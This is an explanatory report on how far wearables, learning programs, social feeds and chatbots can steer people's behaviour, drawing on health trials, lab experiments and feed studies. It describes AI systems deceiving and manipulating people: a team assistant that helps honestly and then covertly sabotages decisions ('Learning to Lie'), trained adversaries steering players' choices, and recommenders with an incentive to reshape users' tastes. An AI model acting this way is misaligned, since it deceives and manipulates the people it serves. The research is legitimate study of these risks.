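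Their broader warning is that people risk becoming predictable and, worse, programmable. A woman who has porridge at seven every morning is predictable without being controlled by anyone. But predictability does help a would-be controller, for the reason Ashby gave. If routines and default settings cut the 64 kinds of afternoon to eight, the app with four messages can narrow the outcomes to as few as two, where before it could leave no fewer than sixteen. An operator can therefore gain better control by shaping a person's surroundings, without making the messages more persuasive.

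Surroundings are also hard to leave. Frischmann and Selinger imagine a technophobic monarch who bans every product of Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Microsoft and Google's parent company overnight, and they think the ban might feel like the end of the world. A customer can walk out of a showroom in a minute, but someone whose lights, shopping, calendar and front door all run through one assistant would have to replace each of them before leaving it.

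## What can worn devices sense, and how much do they change behaviour?

For most people in late 2026, the phone is still the networked device they have with them most often. Manufacturers shipped 255.3 million smartphones between July and September, according to *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026), a press release from the market-research firm IDC. IDC blames the record fall on the cost of memory chips. In IT-Online's *Smartphone shipments tank, with worse to come* (2026), an IDC vice-president says that many buyers are keeping their current phones for longer. The fall in shipments therefore doesn't mean that people are giving up their phones.

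Watches and wristbands come next. Omdia's *Global wearable band shipments rebound in 3Q26 as ASPs hit record highs* (2026), from another research firm, estimates shipments of 56.2 million for the same quarter, or about one for every four or five phones. A fifth of the basic wristbands had no screen. These are almost entirely sensor, and the wearer sees what they have recorded on a phone.

AI glasses are much rarer than phones. A typical pair has a camera, microphones and small speakers near the ears, and connects the wearer to an AI assistant. Cyprus Mail's *Global AI glasses shipments surge past four million units in early 2026* (2026) reports that Omdia counted 4.2 million pairs shipped in the first half of 2026, 81.3 per cent of them by Meta. At that pace, about 120 phones ship for every pair.

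Shipments of smart glasses are growing, but research firms disagree about how fast, partly because they count different products. Omdia puts growth in the first half of 2026 at 127 per cent, while *Global AI Glasses Shipments Surge 263% YoY in H1 2026* (Tang, 2026) reports Counterpoint Research's figure of 263 per cent. For the second quarter, *Global smart eyewear shipments grow 35.3% in Q2* (TechNode, 2026) reports IDC's count of 3.5 million units of "smart eyewear", up 35.3 per cent, with the first decline in China.

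Tang also reports that 96 per cent of AI glasses have no display. They can talk privately to their wearers but cannot show them anything, so they can influence wearers in much the same way as ordinary earbuds, which have no camera. The firm Even Realities sells glasses with a small display but no camera or speakers, and shipped 102,000 pairs in six months.

Other products have failed or met hostility. Cinemas and bars banned wearers of Google Glass, camera glasses from the early 2010s, according to Scientific American's *AI's next battleground is your body*. Humane's AI Pin, a screenless assistant that projected information onto the palm, performed so badly that the company closed in early 2025 and sold most of its business to Hewlett-Packard for $116 million. When the start-up Friend advertised a pendant that acts as an AI companion, New Yorkers wrote "surveillance tool" across its subway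 posters. Even so, Amazon has acquired Bee, which makes an AI wristband, and Meta has acquired Limitless, which makes a pendant.

People who buy a device also don't always keep wearing it. IDC expects the return rate for smart glasses in China to fall below 30 per cent in 2027, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *2027 年中国智能眼镜出货将破 450.6 万台，AI 驱动生态跃迁*, which implies that buyers now return roughly three pairs in ten or more. IDC attributes this partly to glasses that freeze or lose their connection, and adds that wearers do not yet depend on them much. The premise that people keep their devices with them all the time holds for phones and many watches, but not yet for glasses.

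### Measuring and inferring

A worn device *measures* what its sensors respond to directly, such as the swing of an arm. Its software can also *infer* a cause that no sensor registers, but this is a guess. Companies often present measurements and inferences on the same screen with the same confidence, though their reliability can differ greatly.

| Sensor | What it measures | What a program might infer | What can go wrong |
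|---|---|---|---|
| Motion sensor | Acceleration of the wrist or phone | Steps, sleep, idleness | A watch left on a table looks like a wearer sitting still |
| Optical pulse sensor | Light returning from the blood under the skin | Heart rate, exertion, stress | A loose strap or a moving arm disturbs the reading |
| Location receiver | Position, usually to within several metres outdoors | Home, workplace, habits | Walls weaken the signal, and two shops can share a building |
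| Microphone | Sound | Words, speaker, mood | Noise, and other people talking |
| Camera | The scene in front of the wearer | Activity, companions, interests | Small print, poor light, objects out of view |
| Eye tracker | The direction of the eyes | Attention, desire | People stare at things they dislike, or at nothing in particular |

Even turning sound into words requires inference, but devices do it well. *AI at your Fingertips* (Zhao, Amores and colleagues, 2026) describes a ring with a microphone for giving commands to an AI program. The ring got fewer than 5 per cent of words wrong at distances up to 125 centimetres, and wearers could whisper to it with a hand near the mouth. Cameras do less well on fine detail. *VisionClaw* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory test of an assistant of the same name for smart glasses. The assistant succeeded in only 58 per cent of attempts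 to make a note from a printed receipt, mostly because it misread small items.

A program can check a transcript against what the person said. A guess about someone's emotions is harder to check, because often the only thing to compare it with is the person's own report. A device can measure a raised pulse, but fear, coffee and a flight of stairs can all cause one.

Rosenberg's argument relies on machines that read facial expressions. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues (2019) reviewed the evidence in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* and found that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict. But people also express the same emotion in different ways, depending on the culture, the situation and the individual, and the same facial movement can accompany several emotions or none, as when someone scowls in concentration. Much of the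 older evidence for universal expressions came from experiments in which people matched posed photographs to a short list of emotion words, and a short list makes agreement easier.

Suppose a person is angry in 50 of 1,000 moments. She scowls in 30 per cent of the angry moments, which makes 15 scowls, and in 5 per cent of the other 950, which makes about 48. If a camera detects scowls without error and a program reports anger each time, the program will be right in 15 of its 63 reports, or 24 per cent. It will also miss 35 of the 50 angry moments. A better camera would not help, since this one already makes no mistakes. The program needs other evidence, such as what she has just said or who has just walked in.

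This weakens the claim that a device can tell what its wearer feels, but a program may not need to identify feelings to steer behaviour. It could record only that this wearer, with this expression at this time of day, tends to turn down suggestions. Such a rule might work for one person even if nothing similar holds for people in general, but the program would need many of that person's reactions to learn it.

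Intention is hard to sense for the same reason. Glasses can register that a man has looked at a jacket for eight seconds, but that doesn't show whether he wants to buy it or already owns the same one and is wondering whether he paid too much.

### Assistants that speak first

Most assistants wait for a request instead of guessing what the user wants. *Sensible Agent* (Du and Lee, 2025) describes a Google prototype that makes suggestions unprompted through an augmented-reality headset, which lays computer images over the wearer's view. One model interprets a picture from the headset's camera while another estimates how noisy the place is. A language model, guided by six worked examples, then chooses what to suggest, such as a dish from a menu, and whether to say it aloud, show it or do both. The wearer accepts with a nod, a hand gesture, a word or a look, depending on whether her hands are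 free and the room is quiet.

Ten people tried Sensible Agent in 12 scenarios, some in 360-degree video and others staged in a room, and compared it with an assistant they had to address by voice. They rated the mental demand at 21.1 out of 100 with Sensible Agent and 65.0 with the voice assistant. They also preferred Sensible Agent, by 6.0 to 3.8 on a seven-point scale, even though each exchange took longer (28.5 seconds against 16.4) because the program had to propose something and then wait for approval.

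These results concern comfort and effort. The study did not test whether the program's suggestions changed what people chose, and participants in the staged restaurant did not have to eat what they ordered. The drop in effort still matters, because someone who no longer has to work out what to ask for may also spend less time working out what she wants, and it is easy to approve a suggestion with a nod. The wearer still makes the decision, but the program now chooses what to propose.

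VisionClaw is an assistant of this kind that can also act. It runs on Meta's Ray-Ban glasses and sends about one picture a second, along with sound, to Google's Gemini model. When the wearer asks for something, Gemini passes the task to OpenClaw, a program that can browse the web, send email and operate household devices. A wearer can pick up a product and tell the glasses to add it to an Amazon cart.

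In the laboratory, 12 people did four tasks with the full system and with two partial versions: glasses that could not act on what they saw, and a phone program that could act but had no view of the user's surroundings. They finished 13 to 37 per cent faster with the full system. It completed 85.4 per cent of tasks correctly, compared with 97.9 per cent when people used the glasses for information and did the rest themselves. With so few participants, that difference could be due to chance.

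Four members of the research team then wore the glasses in their daily lives in February and March 2026. They logged 555 interactions over 55 days of use. The interactions totalled 25.8 hours, or about 28 minutes per person per day of use, although Liu and colleagues call the system "always-on". The wearer started every interaction by voice. Liu and colleagues report one occasion when the agent volunteered something during an interaction, pointing out a duplicate item in a shopping cart. VisionClaw therefore provides evidence about assistants that see and act, but little about assistants that interrupt the wearer.

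The experience of the four wearers shows how such a device might become hard to give up. In the first days they mostly asked it about the weather, the news and products. As the system accumulated records of their meetings, meals and purchases, they began asking what they had eaten that week or when they had last visited a place. More use gave it more data, which made it more useful. But they had built the system and wanted it to work, so their enthusiasm is weak evidence that other people would feel the same.

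A device also needs a channel that can carry what it has to convey. Zhao and colleagues' ring signalled success with three short clicks and failure with four long buzzes. Some of the 11 people who tried it could not tell the patterns apart, particularly during a simulated drive. With vibration alone, participants felt sure that the ring had heard them but much less sure that the task had gone well. Adding a voice raised their confidence in the outcome by about two points on a seven-point scale. In Ashby's terms, a buzzing ring has very few distinct responses, so it can get people's attention but cannot give them reasons to act.

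### Randomising every prompt

None of these prototypes tested whether a device can change its wearer's behaviour. Health researchers have come closest to testing this, with apps that time their prompts partly using data from a worn sensor. The best-known is HeartSteps, which combines a step-counting wristband with a phone app that suggests a short walk.

Someone the app prompts at the end of the working day may have been about to walk to the station anyway, like the postman whose round was already long enough. Comparing people who have the app with people who don't would show whether the app as a whole helps, but not which kinds of prompt help, or when.

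Researchers handle this with a *micro-randomised trial*, in which chance settles whether the app sends each possible prompt. At every decision point the program first checks whether the person is available. HeartSteps, for example, sends nothing to someone who is already walking. If the person is available, the program in effect tosses a weighted coin. Let *A* be 1 if it sends the suggestion and 0 if it doesn't, and let *Y* be the steps the person takes in the next half-hour. The average effect is

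E[*Y* | *A* = 1, available] − E[*Y* | *A* = 0, available].

Because the phone sends prompts at random, trips to the station happen about equally often with and without a prompt, so their effects cancel out. Each person is compared partly with herself, on similar afternoons when the phone sent nothing.

The first HeartSteps trial lasted 42 days, with five decision points a day: the morning commute, lunchtime, mid-afternoon, the evening commute and after dinner. At each point, the program sent an available participant a suggestion with probability 0.6, or about three a day for someone who was always available. *Practical Considerations for Data Collection and Management in Mobile Health Micro-randomized Trials* (2018) counts 7,770 decision points across the 37 participants (37 × 42 × 5). Having so many decision points allows a small trial to detect small effects, although 7,770 observations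 of 37 people provide less information than one observation of each of 7,770 people.

When the probability of a prompt varies, the analysis needs a correction. Suppose a program prompts at 80 per cent of weekday decision points and 20 per cent of Sunday ones. Simply comparing behaviour with and without a prompt would then partly compare weekdays with Sundays. If the program recorded the probability it used each time, analysts can correct for this by giving more weight to the rarer events, such as a prompt on a Sunday.

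### What the prompts did

In the trial's main analysis of 44 adults, a suggestion raised the number of steps in the next half-hour by an average of 14 per cent, from 253 to 288. The extra 35 steps take about 20 seconds at an ordinary pace. If the suggestions had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 6 per cent of the time, just above the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance.

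The effect behind that average fell steeply during the trial. At the start, a suggestion added 167 steps, or 66 per cent. If the effect fell in a straight line from there, passing through the overall average at mid-trial, it would have reached zero in about the fourth week, though the real decline may not have been straight.

Suggestions to walk added 271 steps at first and 59 on average, while suggestions to stand up or stretch had no detectable effect on step counts. This may be partly because people can stand up and stretch without taking a step.

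Three suggestions a day at 35 steps each add up to about 100 extra steps a day. The real increase would be smaller if people who walked because of a suggestion skipped a walk later. Measuring steps over 30 minutes can't show whether people walked more in total or only walked sooner.

The feedback loop did change behaviour, using short messages and a cheap sensor, but this was far from control in Dennett's sense. The program could not make a wearer take a chosen number of steps, and most of its initial influence was gone within weeks.

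### When a program learns whom to prompt

In the first HeartSteps trial, the program chose its prompts at random and did not learn during the trial. The concern is about systems that do learn, and the second version of HeartSteps was one. *Personalized HeartSteps* (2019) describes a 90-day trial of this version for people with mildly raised blood pressure. A reinforcement learning algorithm decided whether to send a suggestion at each of five daily times that the person had chosen.

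One standard method for such decisions, called Thompson sampling, works roughly as follows. The program keeps an estimate of the gain Δ(*s*) from prompting in a situation *s*, such as a dry weekday lunchtime, and a measure of how uncertain that estimate is. It then sends the prompt with probability

π(*s*) = P(Δ(*s*) > *c* | data so far),

where *c* is an allowance for annoying the person and making later prompts less effective. If the data so far make it 70 per cent likely that the gain exceeds the cost, the program sends the prompt 70 per cent of the time. After each decision it updates the estimate with the steps that followed. Because it goes on staying silent some of the time, it can notice when a prompt that used to work has stopped working.

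Such a program gets limited practice because frequent messages burden people. In the later HeartSteps trials, the program also sent messages at random asking people to get up after sitting for a long time. *Evaluation of the HeartSteps Online Sampling Algorithm* (Meng, Dempsey and colleagues, 2025) analysed these messages for 82 adults. A Fitbit wristband sent step counts to a server, which checked each wearer's steps every five minutes over a 12-hour day. Anyone who had taken fewer than 150 steps in the previous 40 minutes counted as sedentary. The researchers aimed for an average of only 1.5 messages a day, because more would have been a burden.

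To spread an average of 1.5 messages evenly over a day, the program divides the day into three four-hour blocks, each with 48 checks, and aims for an average of half a message per block. If it were known that the wearer would be sitting at 20 of the 48 checks, the program could send a message at each of those 20 with probability 0.5 / 20 = 0.025. But nobody can know in the morning how long the wearer will sit that afternoon, so the program has to keep forecasting.

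Over the period Meng and colleagues analysed, the server made 1,356,912 checks. At 87.7 per cent of them the wearer was not sedentary or not available, because she had been active recently, had received another notification within the hour, or had switched on do-not-disturb, or because her wristband was out of contact. The program sent 10,137 messages, fewer than one per hundred checks. The sensor could have supported far more messages than the researchers thought people would tolerate.

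The data were also incomplete. The researchers left out 12 of the 94 participants because of technical problems, mostly Fitbit displays that had not been set up properly. A server fault also lost nearly eight weeks of step counts in early 2020. A company with more engineers would have fewer of these ordinary failures, but a learning system still has to work with the data it receives.

Larger programmes have reported small gains. *NudgeRank* (2024) describes a system that chose health messages for a large population over 12 weeks. In a physical activity programme, people who received the messages took 6.17 per cent more steps a day (about 180) than people who did not. Among those who had also joined a nutrition programme, the difference was 1.89 per cent (about 70 steps). Participants who opened more messages also walked more, which the paper presents as a dose-response relationship. But keen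 walkers are probably more likely to open messages about walking, so this pattern would appear even if the messages had no effect.

The VALENTINE trial found that text messages tailored to each heart patient's situation could raise activity early in rehabilitation. ConsultantLive's *Periodic Text Messages Can Improve Daily Activity During Cardiac Rehab* reports that the effect varied over time and with the device patients wore.

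*Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (2026) describes ADAPT, a planned trial that will follow 150 cardiac rehabilitation patients for about 36 weeks each. Reinforcement learning will personalise the prompts for about half of them. Patients must first wear a Fitbit for at least eight hours a day on seven days, then spend a week receiving suggestions at random with probability 0.5 to give the algorithm initial data. ADAPT will follow patients for six times as long as the first HeartSteps trial did, so it should show whether a program that learns can slow the decline that HeartSteps found.

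### Tiring of the prompt, and of the device

Researchers had expected some decline, and *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (2020) lists habituation and the burden of the prompts as possible causes. HeartSteps therefore looks more like the dentist example with habituation than the one with independent tries.

Sending fewer prompts, varying them or keeping them for moments when they are likely to work can slow habituation, but each method has a drawback for whoever runs the loop. Fewer prompts mean less influence and less data to learn from. Varied prompts require a larger stock of messages. Language models have made those easy to write, but no HeartSteps result shows how people respond when every prompt is newly written.

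Another approach is to pay people. The Carrot Rewards app rewarded Canadians for reaching step goals, and *Evaluating the Carrot Rewards App* found that after 12 weeks inactive users were still walking about 874 more steps a day than at the outset. Active users were down by about 481 over the evaluation. The study suggests that colder weather or leaving the phone at home might explain the drop. Both changes may also partly reflect how users were grouped. If researchers sort people by how much they walked in one particular fortnight, some of the "inactive" ones were walking less than usual and would have walked more later without any reward, while some of the "active" ones would have walked less.

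Targets can also discourage people. Zhou, Fukuoka and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Machine Learning–Based Automated Personalized Daily Step Goals*, cite growing evidence that giving everyone the same fixed goal can fail to increase activity or even reduce it. Their trial compared a constant goal of 10,000 steps with goals that a program adjusted to each person. A controller that sets a goal too far from what someone already does may lose that person's cooperation.

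People can also escape the loop by ignoring the app or taking the device off. *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization*, a reanalysis of the first HeartSteps trial, dropped every participant who had never interacted with the app, leaving 27 of 37. *The Nudging Effect on Tracking Activity* (2022) gave Fitbits to 28 people for about six months and tried five kinds of email to keep them wearing the watches. One email told participants that a third of them had not worn theirs in the past 30 days. That figure may not be a careful count, since it was meant to prod people, but the study clearly had a problem with participants abandoning their watches.

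Abandoned devices also distort the evidence. *A dynamic Bayesian network approach to modeling engagement and walking behavior* models ten people from HeartSteps II, a year-long trial in Southern California, who were chosen partly because less than 40 per cent of each person's key data was missing. That condition is reasonable for a detailed model of how someone responds, but it selects people who kept the device on and kept answering, and they may well be easier to influence than those who stopped.

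### Volunteers who wanted to walk

Everyone in these trials had agreed to take part, and most presumably wanted to be more active. *Advancing Behavioral Intervention and Theory Development for Mobile Health* is the protocol for HeartSteps II, in which participants set their own activity goals, wear a Fitbit for at least ten hours a day and are paid at the end. These loops therefore coached people towards their own goals.

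The trials therefore cannot show what the same loop would do with an objective its wearer did not share. One might expect it to do worse. If a device that helps people do something they already want adds 35 steps and the effect then fades, a device working against them should have a smaller effect. People who noticed would also have a reason to take it off that the volunteers never had. On this reading, the HeartSteps result is close to an upper limit for prompts of this kind.

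However, walking takes time and effort, often at an inconvenient moment, and has to be repeated the next day. Many commercial objectives require much less. Someone who would not leave her desk for a walk might still accept the first restaurant her glasses suggest, especially if she has no strong preference. An operator might also hide its objective, whereas the goal of HeartSteps was explicit.

The trials used short suggestions on a phone, not a voice that can reply. Other experiments have tested how far conversation can persuade people. Participants in the trials could also ignore a prompt without penalty, while people who wear devices at work are sometimes penalised for doing so.

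VisionClaw's logs are slight evidence of how attempts at the easier objectives might turn out. Shopping made up 19 per cent of its interactions, and the four wearers could add an item to a cart with one sentence. But even though they had built the system themselves, they would not let it complete a purchase until they had checked the order on a screen.

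## How far can a learning system steer choices and beliefs through what people see and hear?

The HeartSteps app had only a few chances a day to influence someone, and it could not control what else happened to them. A program that runs a computer game, by contrast, gets a reaction every few seconds and decides almost everything the player sees. Games therefore show how well a learning system can steer people when nearly everything favours it. Social media feeds and conversations are messier, and closer to the conditions a worn device would face.

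### A trained opponent in three games

In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) describe an "adversary", a program that learns to push people towards choices somebody else has picked. They built it in two stages.

They began with records of people playing a game normally, and used them to fit a *learner model*, a program that predicts a player's next move. It is a recurrent neural network, which means that it keeps a running summary of the game so far. After each move it updates the summary and gives every possible next action *a* a probability π(*a*). Training adjusts the network to make

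*L* = −Σ log π(*a*ₜ)

as small as possible, where the sum runs over the moves *a*ₜ that players actually made. If the model gave a move a probability of 0.9 before the player made it, that move adds about 0.1 to the total. A move that the model thought had only a 0.1 chance adds 2.3. The networks were tiny by modern standards, as Dezfouli and colleagues needed only three to ten units to predict people in these games.

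The researchers then froze the learner model and used it as a simulated player to train the adversary by reinforcement learning. The adversary received a reward whenever the simulated player did what the researchers wanted. Training took hundreds of thousands of steps, far more than anyone could run on human volunteers. Real people, recruited online, played against the adversary only after it was fully trained.

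In the simplest game, a player repeatedly chose between two squares on a screen. Each choice produced either a smiley face worth one cent or a sad face worth nothing. The adversary had to make the player favour one square, the target. Before every choice, it decided which squares would pay, but it had to place exactly 25 rewards on each, so it could not just withhold all rewards from the other square.

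The 157 players chose the target square 70 per cent of the time on average, although both squares offered the same number of rewards. In simulations against the learner model, the adversary rewarded the target early, until the player had settled on it, and then assigned the other square's rewards to turns when the player was unlikely to choose that square. Some simulated players kept testing the other square but went straight back to the target when they found nothing, so the adversary put a reward on the other square just after they had left it.

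The adversary worked in a feedback loop with each real player, using the learner model's running summary of the player's moves as an estimate of the player's state. Dezfouli and colleagues also tested two adversaries against the model of human players. The one trained on human data achieved 76 per cent, while one trained to exploit a standard textbook learning algorithm achieved only 58 per cent. Both had the same moves available, so the difference came from knowing how this kind of player learns, which is the knowledge that Ashby's law requires.

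The next game tested self-restraint. In each of 350 trials, players had to press the space bar if they saw a common shape and hold back if they saw a rare one, which appeared in a tenth of the trials. The adversary had no information about the individual player and could change only the order of the shapes. The 139 people who played against it made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the rare shapes came at random. The adversary had learned to put more of the rare shapes near the end, when people were more likely to slip. Dezfouli and colleagues consider any significant change an achievement in such a simple task, which seems fair, but about two extra errors in 350 trials is a small effect.

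In the last game, a trust game, a human investor received 20 units in each of ten rounds and could send some of them to a trustee. The experimenters tripled whatever the investor sent, and the trustee then decided how much to return. Two versions of the adversary played the trustee. One version's objective was to earn as much as possible. It repaid generously at first, cut its repayments once the investor had begun to trust it, and returned nothing in the final round. With 209 investors, it earned significantly more than a trustee that repaid at random.

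The other version tried to make the two players' total earnings equal. If an investor sends 10 units, the trustee receives 30, and returning 10 leaves both players with 20. But an investor who sends only 4 units keeps 16, while the trustee gets 12 at most, so no repayment can close the gap. The adversary therefore had to get cautious investors to send more, which it did by repaying them well in the early rounds. Among 155 investors, it produced a smaller gap in earnings than random repayment did. The adversary steered people in much the same way in both versions, despite their different objectives.

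### Why a small game helps the adversary

In the game with the squares, the researchers could have chosen either square as the target, as Dennett's definition of control requires. But players picked the square that wasn't the target about 30% of the time, even though the setting was unusually favorable to the adversary.

The player had two possible actions, and the adversary had four ways of assigning rewards to them. The adversary had few disturbances to counter, because no friend was recommending a square and no rival adversary was trying to influence the same clicks. Hundreds of earlier players had faced the same choices, which gave the learner model plenty of relevant data. The players had no reason to prefer one square to the other apart from the rewards, which the adversary assigned.

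Daily life lacks most of these advantages, and the learner model would be the first part to become less reliable. It can predict people only in situations like the ones in its training data. An adversary deliberately creates unusual situations, where the predictions may be wrong, and Dezfouli and colleagues kept their networks small partly to limit this problem. Daily life has far more unusual situations, such as a sick child and a cancelled train on the same day, than a game with two squares.

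A later experiment, *Learning to Lie* (2025), was slightly closer to ordinary work because it put the adversary inside a team. Each of 25 human teams had an AI assistant that helped honestly for ten rounds and then tried to damage the team's decisions for fifteen. In thirteen teams, the assistant planned its attacks with a machine-learning model of how people respond to advice, and these teams scored significantly below the level projected from their first ten rounds. In the other twelve, the assistant used a simpler psychological model, and the drop in scores could have been due to chance. As in the experiment with the squares, a better model of people made the attack more effective. The projection is sound only if an undisturbed team would have carried on as it began.

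These results support a weaker version of Chollet's claim that simple patterns can exploit the human mind, and so does research on images. Engineers can make an image-recognition program misidentify a picture by altering it so slightly that a person barely notices. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* reports that such alterations also sway people's judgements, but far less than they sway machines. People do have exploitable regularities, but the success of these alterations against machines is a poor guide to how easily a program can fool people.

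### Why a feed might gain by changing tastes

Social media feeds control far less of a person's surroundings than games do, but they reach billions of people and can run for years. They are usually designed to maximize engagement, such as clicks or viewing time. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) explains why such a system could score higher by changing what its users like.

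They describe a user's tastes at time *t* as a list of numbers *u*ₜ and each item as another list *x*ₜ, so that the engagement from the item is the product *u*ₜ · *x*ₜ. A system that cares only about the next click has to take the user's tastes as they are and find an item to match. A system that maximises the total over months,

Σ *u*ₜ · *x*ₜ,

has another option, because today's items affect tomorrow's tastes. It can move *u* towards something that is easier to satisfy or that holds people longer.

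Suppose a man watches gardening videos for five minutes a day, which comes to 500 minutes over 100 days. Suppose also that if his feed showed him political quarrels instead, he would watch for only two minutes a day for the first 20 days, but would then have acquired a taste for them and watch for eight. His total would be 20 × 2 + 80 × 8 = 680 minutes. A system that maximized only the next day's viewing time would never make the switch, because it would lose three minutes on the first day. A system that learned from long-run totals could learn to make the switch by trial and error, without any representation of politics, gardening or the man's interests.

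Carroll and colleagues tested the idea on simulated users. A reinforcement-learning recommender pushed the users' tastes towards a single spot. Under random recommendations, their tastes stayed fairly spread out and drifted the other way. The reinforcement-learning system scored 35 per cent worse than a short-sighted one on a measure that penalises departures from the drift seen under random recommendations. The short-sighted system also pushed tastes towards that spot, though less strongly, so making a recommender short-sighted would not remove the problem.

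The simulated users changed their tastes according to a rule the researchers took from earlier work, so the simulation shows an incentive but cannot show how far real tastes move. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had measured how much undesirable influence of this kind occurs in practice. The incentive is real, though, as they cite YouTube and Meta among the companies that had worked on reinforcement learning for recommendations.

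### What happened when researchers reordered real feeds

For a while, the best field evidence supported the sceptics' view. In studies with Meta, researchers changed the Facebook and Instagram feeds of large numbers of people by putting posts in chronological order, removing reshared posts or showing less from like-minded sources. They found no detectable effect on political attitudes.

Newer experiments have found effects, mostly small ones. Several measure *affective polarisation*, or how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other, often by asking them to rate each party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100 degrees. In 2025, Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to move hostile political posts down people's feeds on X, formerly Twitter. After ten days, the gap between the two ratings had narrowed by 2.1 degrees.

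Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a similar but longer and larger experiment around the 2024 US presidential election. They also used a browser extension, this time to change Facebook, Reddit and X feeds for six months. The 9,386 participants saw either their ordinary feeds or one of five altered versions. One version ranked posts higher if they showed qualities such as compassion and curiosity, and lower if they contained insults or moral outrage. Another added news from 95 credible sources across the political spectrum.

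Across the five versions, the thermometer gap narrowed by about 1.5 degrees, and an overall index of polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. If scores on that index follow a bell curve, that drop moves someone from the middle of the population to about the 49th percentile. Stray and colleagues note that American polarisation has risen by about 0.6 degrees a year, so 1.5 degrees reverses roughly two and a half years of it. Both descriptions are accurate, but the percentile is a better guide to how much any one participant changed.

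The altered feeds had no detectable effect on news knowledge, well-being, empathy for the other side or support for partisan violence. Participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. They spent about 22 seconds less a day on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. Stray and colleagues conclude that a platform can make its feed less divisive without losing its audience. The small changes in use also mean that a company could shift its users' attitudes a little in whichever direction it preferred without losing much business.

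Several features of the experiment probably made the effects smaller than those a platform could achieve. The extension worked only on desktop computers, while most people use social media on phones. It changed the feeds of scattered individuals, so their friends and the people who write the posts had no reason to behave differently. The altered feeds also ranked posts by fixed standards, rather than learning how to reduce polarisation from changes in each participant's attitudes. A company that wanted its feed to learn this way would need to measure attitudes frequently, and people reveal those less readily than their taste in videos.

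However, more than 17,000 people installed the extension, and the analysis covers only those who kept it for at least a week and completed a survey. People who dislike a changed feed can leave, and Stray and colleagues could not measure the attitudes of those who did.

A commercial feed can have larger effects than one designed to calm people down. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues switched X users in the United States between the platform's algorithmic feed and a chronological one in 2023. People who moved to the algorithmic feed became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues Republicans consider important, such as inflation and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable.

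Switching people the other way, from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one, had little effect. Gauthier and colleagues ran both experiments at once and traced the difference to the accounts people followed. The algorithm had shown users more posts from conservative activists, and some users had begun following them. Those users still followed the activists after the algorithm was turned off, so their chronological feeds kept showing the activists' posts.

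This may explain why the Meta studies found so little. Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism* notes that those studies switched the algorithm off for people who had already used it, so they could not show whether it had shaped their views earlier. It also means that turning a system off may not undo its influence. Frischmann and Selinger's concern about surroundings applies here, because the feed had changed users' surroundings in a way that lasted after it was turned off.

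The experiment detected no change in which party people identified with. The University of St.Gallen, where Hodler works, suggests that opinions on current issues shift faster than political identity, which might take much longer to change than the several weeks the experiment lasted. The results also don't show that anyone at X intended the shift in opinions. According to Nature Asia, people on the algorithmic feed also used the platform more, so the shift could be a by-product of a system optimized for engagement.

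A 4.7-point change arguably leaves the great majority of users where they were, so it amounts at most to steering a population, with little control over any one user.

### Talking people round

Unlike a feed, which can only choose among posts that other people have written, a chatbot can write its own messages and answer objections. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tests how persuasive this makes AI systems by pitting them against people with strong reasons to win.

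Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a persuader, and rated the proposal again. The researchers did not tell them whether the persuader was an AI or a human. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics, so a persuader's effect is how much more ratings changed than in that group.

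| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift achieved, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of practice in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | About 8 hours of paid research, 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | A further 8 hours with a tool built around the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |
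| Professional canvassers | The issues a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues themselves and competed for a top prize of £1,000 and a bonus for each conversation. The coaching tool let them practise against the AI, see how far each of their past conversations had moved the other person, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Their results were only one point better with the tool, a difference that could have been chance. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two studies had an estimated effect above the AI's average.

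The AI's advantage in these trials seems to have come from writing more and answering faster, rather than from reading each person's reactions and finding the right approach for them, as Rosenberg expected of a conversational agent. It wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did exactly as well as the coached debaters. The limited AI could still read and respond to every reply, so it was no better than the debaters at adapting to people.

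The unrestricted AI filled its longer replies with factual claims, making about 37 per conversation, compared with 12 for the limited AI. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg and others, 2025) had already found that supplying information was an AI's most effective strategy, and that the number of checkable claims predicts how much people's views change. The same pattern appeared in the new trials across both human and AI persuaders. However, the limit reduced the length, speed and number of claims together, so comparing the two AIs cannot show which matters most. Participants did rate the limited AI much lower for the strength of its arguments and for how much they had learned, and only somewhat lower for making them feel understood.

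Accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion, and participants who had heard more false claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had lied. These results weaken the hope that people will resist a persuasive machine by noticing its mistakes.

Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that conditions in the trials favoured persuasion. Participants were paid volunteers who had agreed to a conversation, and few people outside a survey will spend 14 minutes typing to a stranger about policy. Many people also never encounter a given persuader, and the number of people reached may matter more for mass influence than how persuasive each encounter is. A company that already supplies someone's assistant can reach that person much more easily, but it would still have to get them to discuss the subject.

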